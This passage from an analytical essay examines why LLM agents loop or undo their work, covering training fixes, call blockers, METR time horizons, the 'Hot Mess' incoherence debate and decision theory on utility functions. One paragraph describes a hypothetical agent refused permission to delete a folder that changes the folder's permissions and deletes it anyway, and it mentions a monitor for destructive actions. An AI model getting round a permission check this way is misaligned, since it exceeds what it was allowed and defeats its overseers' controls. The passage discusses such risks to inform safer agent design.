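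For Qwen3-8B, loops seem to be mostly a symptom of failure rather than a cause, since removing nearly all of them hardly changed its success rate. On the 164 of 300 tasks where the trained agent averaged four steps or fewer, the trained and untrained agents both solved 30.1% of their runs, but the trained agent took 2.7 steps on average and the untrained agent took 13.0.

The trained agent seems to have learned when to give up more than how to make progress. Chen and colleagues restored 250 points where an agent had looped, then recorded the next action at temperature zero. Training reduced repeats from 15.6% to 6.0% of these actions and raised final answers from 3.6% to 24.0%. Both before and after training, about 20% of the actions matched the one that had originally broken the loop.

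Training with a higher learning rate reduced the loop rate further, to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. If we judged agents by loop rate alone, this one would rank above the agent that solved 25.9%.

Shorter runs don't explain all of the reduction, though. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%.

The gains for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B are better evidence that loops cause some failures, perhaps by using up turns. But training may have improved these models in other ways. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on loop pairs from other environments, its success on CodeGym rose to 31.3% while its loop rate stayed at 55.3%. This was a single run, but it suggests that such training can raise an agent's success rate without reducing its loops.

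Giving the untrained Qwen3-14B an extra turn for every exact repeat could separate these explanations. If loops do harm only by using up turns, the extra turns should raise its success about as much as training did.

### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit, or ending a stuck run | None, but it limits the waste | Can end a run that would have recovered |
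| Blocking repeated calls | None, since the agent still proposes them | Can return an outdated result |
| Removing a step and sending a message | A cycle the agent has not noticed, and possibly copying | Can remove useful information |
| Describing a failed call | Copying | Can hide what the agent needs to correct |
| Banning failed calls at the decoder | Copying, or writing the same call again from the same context | Prevents a retry after a temporary fault |
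| Improving the compaction prompt | A lost record, or losing one's place in the task | Needs an environment that developers can restore |
| Training on the agent's own loops | A learned tendency to repeat calls | Can make the agent stop too early |
| Plans, or a threshold for switching | Noisy re-deciding | Can keep the agent on a bad approach |

None of these experiments tested a remedy on loops caused by conflicting preferences. A blocker for exact repeats would probably miss the date-parser agent, whose edits differ each time it switches designs. A monitor might stop it from switching, but the agent could still have the preferences that made it switch.

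Blocking repeated calls can also cause new mistakes. If a coding agent fixes a bug and reruns the same test, a blocker that returns the earlier result will wrongly show that the test still fails. Gao and colleagues found that outdated results like this can lead a model to undo its own fix. A blocker for coding agents should therefore allow a repeated call whenever the files have changed since the last one. In doubtful cases, the terminal agent lets the user approve a single repeat, but this works only if someone is there to answer.

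Training also reduces useful repeats, though less severely. When repeating a call would have returned something new, Qwen3-8B repeated it in 51.7% of samples before training and 36.1% after.

Getting an agent out of a loop can also make it more dangerous. An agent without permission to delete a folder does no harm by repeating the refused command, but if it can't repeat the command, it might change the folder's permissions and delete it. Gumaan warns that an agent that keeps trying new calls after several failures may do more damage than one that gets stuck. Gumaan also argues that agents still need step limits, and confirmation before actions with side effects, even when the harness prevents loops. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether an agent's actions still fit its current goal and applies its strictest threshold to destructive actions.

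## Do better models loop less, and does that make them coherent?

Several comparisons suggest that newer models repeat themselves less, though most of the evidence is indirect. If looping disappeared as models improved, it would need no special remedy.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, made an early comparison in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers read 31 failed runs by an agent using GPT-4 1106, a 2023 model, and 32 runs by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

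Agents also seem to run out of turns less often. According to Chen and colleagues, agents in an early benchmark, AgentBench, exceeded their limits mainly because they repeated earlier content. In *ProgramBench* (2026), nine models tried to rebuild programs from scratch, and in 98.1% of 1,800 runs the agent chose to submit its work before reaching a limit. The two benchmarks have different tasks and limits, though, and an agent can still waste many steps before it submits.

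In Jiang and colleagues' refactoring experiment, GPT-5.5 undid far fewer of its own additions than GPT-5.4 did. But GPT-5.5 is also the model that kept checking an answer it already had, so a newer model can undo less and still do a lot of unnecessary work.

Better models may also repeat themselves in more useful ways. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents write whole code repositories, strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 alternated between editing and testing, while weaker ones alternated between listing and reading files, often without editing anything. A detector based only on the type of action would find cycles in both groups.

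Being good at single decisions doesn't prevent loops. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a model called Jev-1.13.0 chose the right tool for all 200 requests in one test. In interactive tasks, the same model counted as looping if it took an action in a state where it had already taken that action at least twice. It looped in 44 of 134 household tasks, 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks. It still completed 24 of the 159 tasks in which it looped, so its success rate doesn't show how often this happened.

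Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro looped about half as often as Gemini 3.1 Flash, but found no steady trend with size among the Qwen3 models. The only commercial models they tested were Google's, so their results don't show how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos Preview loops.

### Longer tasks and wasted steps

The best-known evidence that agents can now finish long tasks is METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

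$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human expert's time, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent should complete 80% of four-hour tasks.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

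The formula doesn't include the number of steps the agent takes. An agent that finishes a task in 50 actions gets the same credit as one that takes 500, provided both stay within the token and time limits. Loops therefore reduce the horizon only if they make the agent fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of the run, because repeated failures can turn a task that needs twenty operations into a run of eighty.

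The horizon is still indirect evidence that agents have become better at keeping track of their work. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that forgot its earlier attempts would probably fail many such tasks. METR also says agents take fewer actions than people do on the tasks the agents complete.

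However, equal proportional increases in the horizon don't mean equal increases in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's measure using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

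METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, which makes it easier for an agent to know when to stop. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports further tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse when the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. An agent often needs this kind of judgement to choose between two software designs.

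A different METR measure does count wasted work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. On a project to speed up the training of a small language model, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Loops would lower the horizon by raising the agent's costs, but so would reasonable ideas that didn't work. The people on the project also spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

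### Are the errors of better models less consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers divide variance by total error and call the result *error-incoherence*, which they first called "incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors average out scores close to 1.

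They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, safety questions and software repair. For software repair, they recorded which tests each patch passed. Suppose an agent passes a certain test with probability $p$, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2 + p(1-p)} = p$$

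On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. An agent that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1, so the better agent counts as more incoherent. With several tests, error-incoherence is an average of the pass rates, with more weight on the tests the agent fails more often.

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones. Their average scores were similar, so a difference in pass rate can't explain this result.

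The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. The larger of these models got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

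RobertM, in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that error-incoherence fell as Gemma3 models got larger on four of five groups of questions. He also objects to the measure because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes an error.

In replies to the same post, the paper's researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They maintained that the link between incoherence and task length is very robust, and that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent.

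*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the link between longer attempts and more varied answers. A long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. The variation would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering them.

Error-incoherence compares the results of separate runs, not the decisions within a run, and this is its main limitation for studying agents that undo their work. If an agent at temperature zero switches from A to B and back in every run, and always fails the same tests, its error-incoherence is 0. If an agent undoes its fix three times but always submits a correct patch, there is no error to measure.

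The findings do fit the idea that noisy judgement causes some reversals. Hägele and colleagues argue that random variation builds up over a run unless something corrects it. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They note that agents usually can't average whole runs, because an agent can't undo its actions in the world. But an agent could average several judgements before it acts. In the earlier model of noisy judgement, averaging four independent comparisons at each step would reduce the number of switches in 100 steps from 43 to 27.

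*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that most of the measured inconsistency comes from models losing track of relevant information over a long context. It suggests testing this by repeating the information just before the decision and checking whether the error disappears, but it reports no results from such a test.

### Does wasted work push agents towards coherence?

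Even when nobody exploits an agent, its wasted work makes users pay for extra tokens and wait longer, so they may choose an agent that wastes less. Developers can also penalise waste in training. Both pressures could push agents towards coherence.

Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for a correct fix and deducts 0.01 for each step. The date-parser agent gets 0.9 if it stops with design A at step 10, and 0.7 if it switches to B, returns to A and stops at step 30. Training will make the shorter run more likely. Chen and colleagues cite a training method called RLTR that includes a similar penalty for redundant tool calls.

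If the reward depends only on success, a long successful run gets the same 1 point as a short one, so training does not favour the shorter run. Selecting runs only for success can even teach an agent to loop. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) trained models on runs that had passed every test, and found that some of these runs severely damaged performance. They contained long series of nearly identical actions, usually reading files in small pieces, and the model learned to repeat them. The researchers therefore removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

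Training that penalises waste doesn't necessarily correct the preferences that cause it. An agent can avoid the penalty by keeping better records or by giving up sooner. Training also puts little pressure on conflicts that rarely lead to waste. For example, an agent could have cyclic preferences over three designs and never face all three in training.

### Avoiding losses without a utility function

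Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced agents will avoid dominated courses of action, and will therefore act as if they maximise expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports the second step. The theorem that people usually cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, lists the conditions that preferences must meet to fit a utility function. It doesn't imply that an agent that breaks those conditions will suffer losses. People use money-pump arguments to try to show that it will, but these arguments need further assumptions that may be false.

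One of the theorem's conditions rules out incomplete preferences. Thornley argues that an agent with such preferences can avoid loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

Suppose the date-parser agent can't rank designs A and B. With 90 steps left, it gives up A and builds B. At step 30 it could return to A, but it would have only 70 steps left to work on it. Thornley's policy rules this out because the agent has already turned down a better version of A, the one with 90 steps left. The agent therefore keeps B, which doesn't go against its preferences because it never preferred the worse version of A to B.

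This agent avoids a dominated course of action, but no utility function fits its preferences. It prefers A with 90 steps left to A with 70 steps left, yet it is willing to choose either way between B and each version of A. A utility function would have to give both versions the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the agent's preference for the first.

To follow the policy, the agent has to remember the options it rejected, which a summary might leave out. Thornley also assumes that the agent knows which choices are coming and can reason backwards from them. Rejected options are irrelevant under Gustafsson's separability premise, but training could still favour the policy if following it saves steps.

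Thornley's argument doesn't cover cyclic preferences. An agent that has them can still follow a rule of never completing a cycle. The earlier agent with cyclic preferences would move from A to B and from B to C, then refuse to return to A. The rule limits its losses, but the agent ends up with C and 60 steps left, when it could have kept A, which it prefers to C, and had 80 steps left. Whichever design it stops at, it could have had another that it prefers, as long as its preferences are strong enough to justify the steps used in switching.

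The rule can also prevent useful changes. If the user bans new libraries after the agent has built C, returning to A may be the best option. The rule could make an exception for new information, but the agent would then have to distinguish new information from a change in wording. An agent that foresaw the cycle might avoid starting it and so give up fewer options.

### An agent that never loops

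Looping less, avoiding dominated courses of action and behaving consistently with a single utility function are three different things. An agent can do the first two without the third, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent repairs the same program in three separate runs. In each run it chooses between two designs, builds the one it chose and stops. The instructions and the information about the designs are the same each time.

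| Designs available | Agent's choice | Repeated or undone actions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | None |
| B and C | C | None |
| A and C | A | None |

The agent's loop rate is zero. In each run it gets whichever of the two available designs it prefers, so it never follows a dominated course of action. But its choices form the same cycle as before, so no utility function fits them. Counting "B instead of A" and "B instead of C" as different outcomes would remove the cycle, but almost any behaviour could be made to count as coherent this way.

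An agent with a single utility function can still loop. The agent that kept checking its backup always had the same goal, to lose as few steps as possible, but it forgot each check. Training that penalised extra steps would encourage that agent to keep a record. It would not change the agent in the table, which already wastes no steps.
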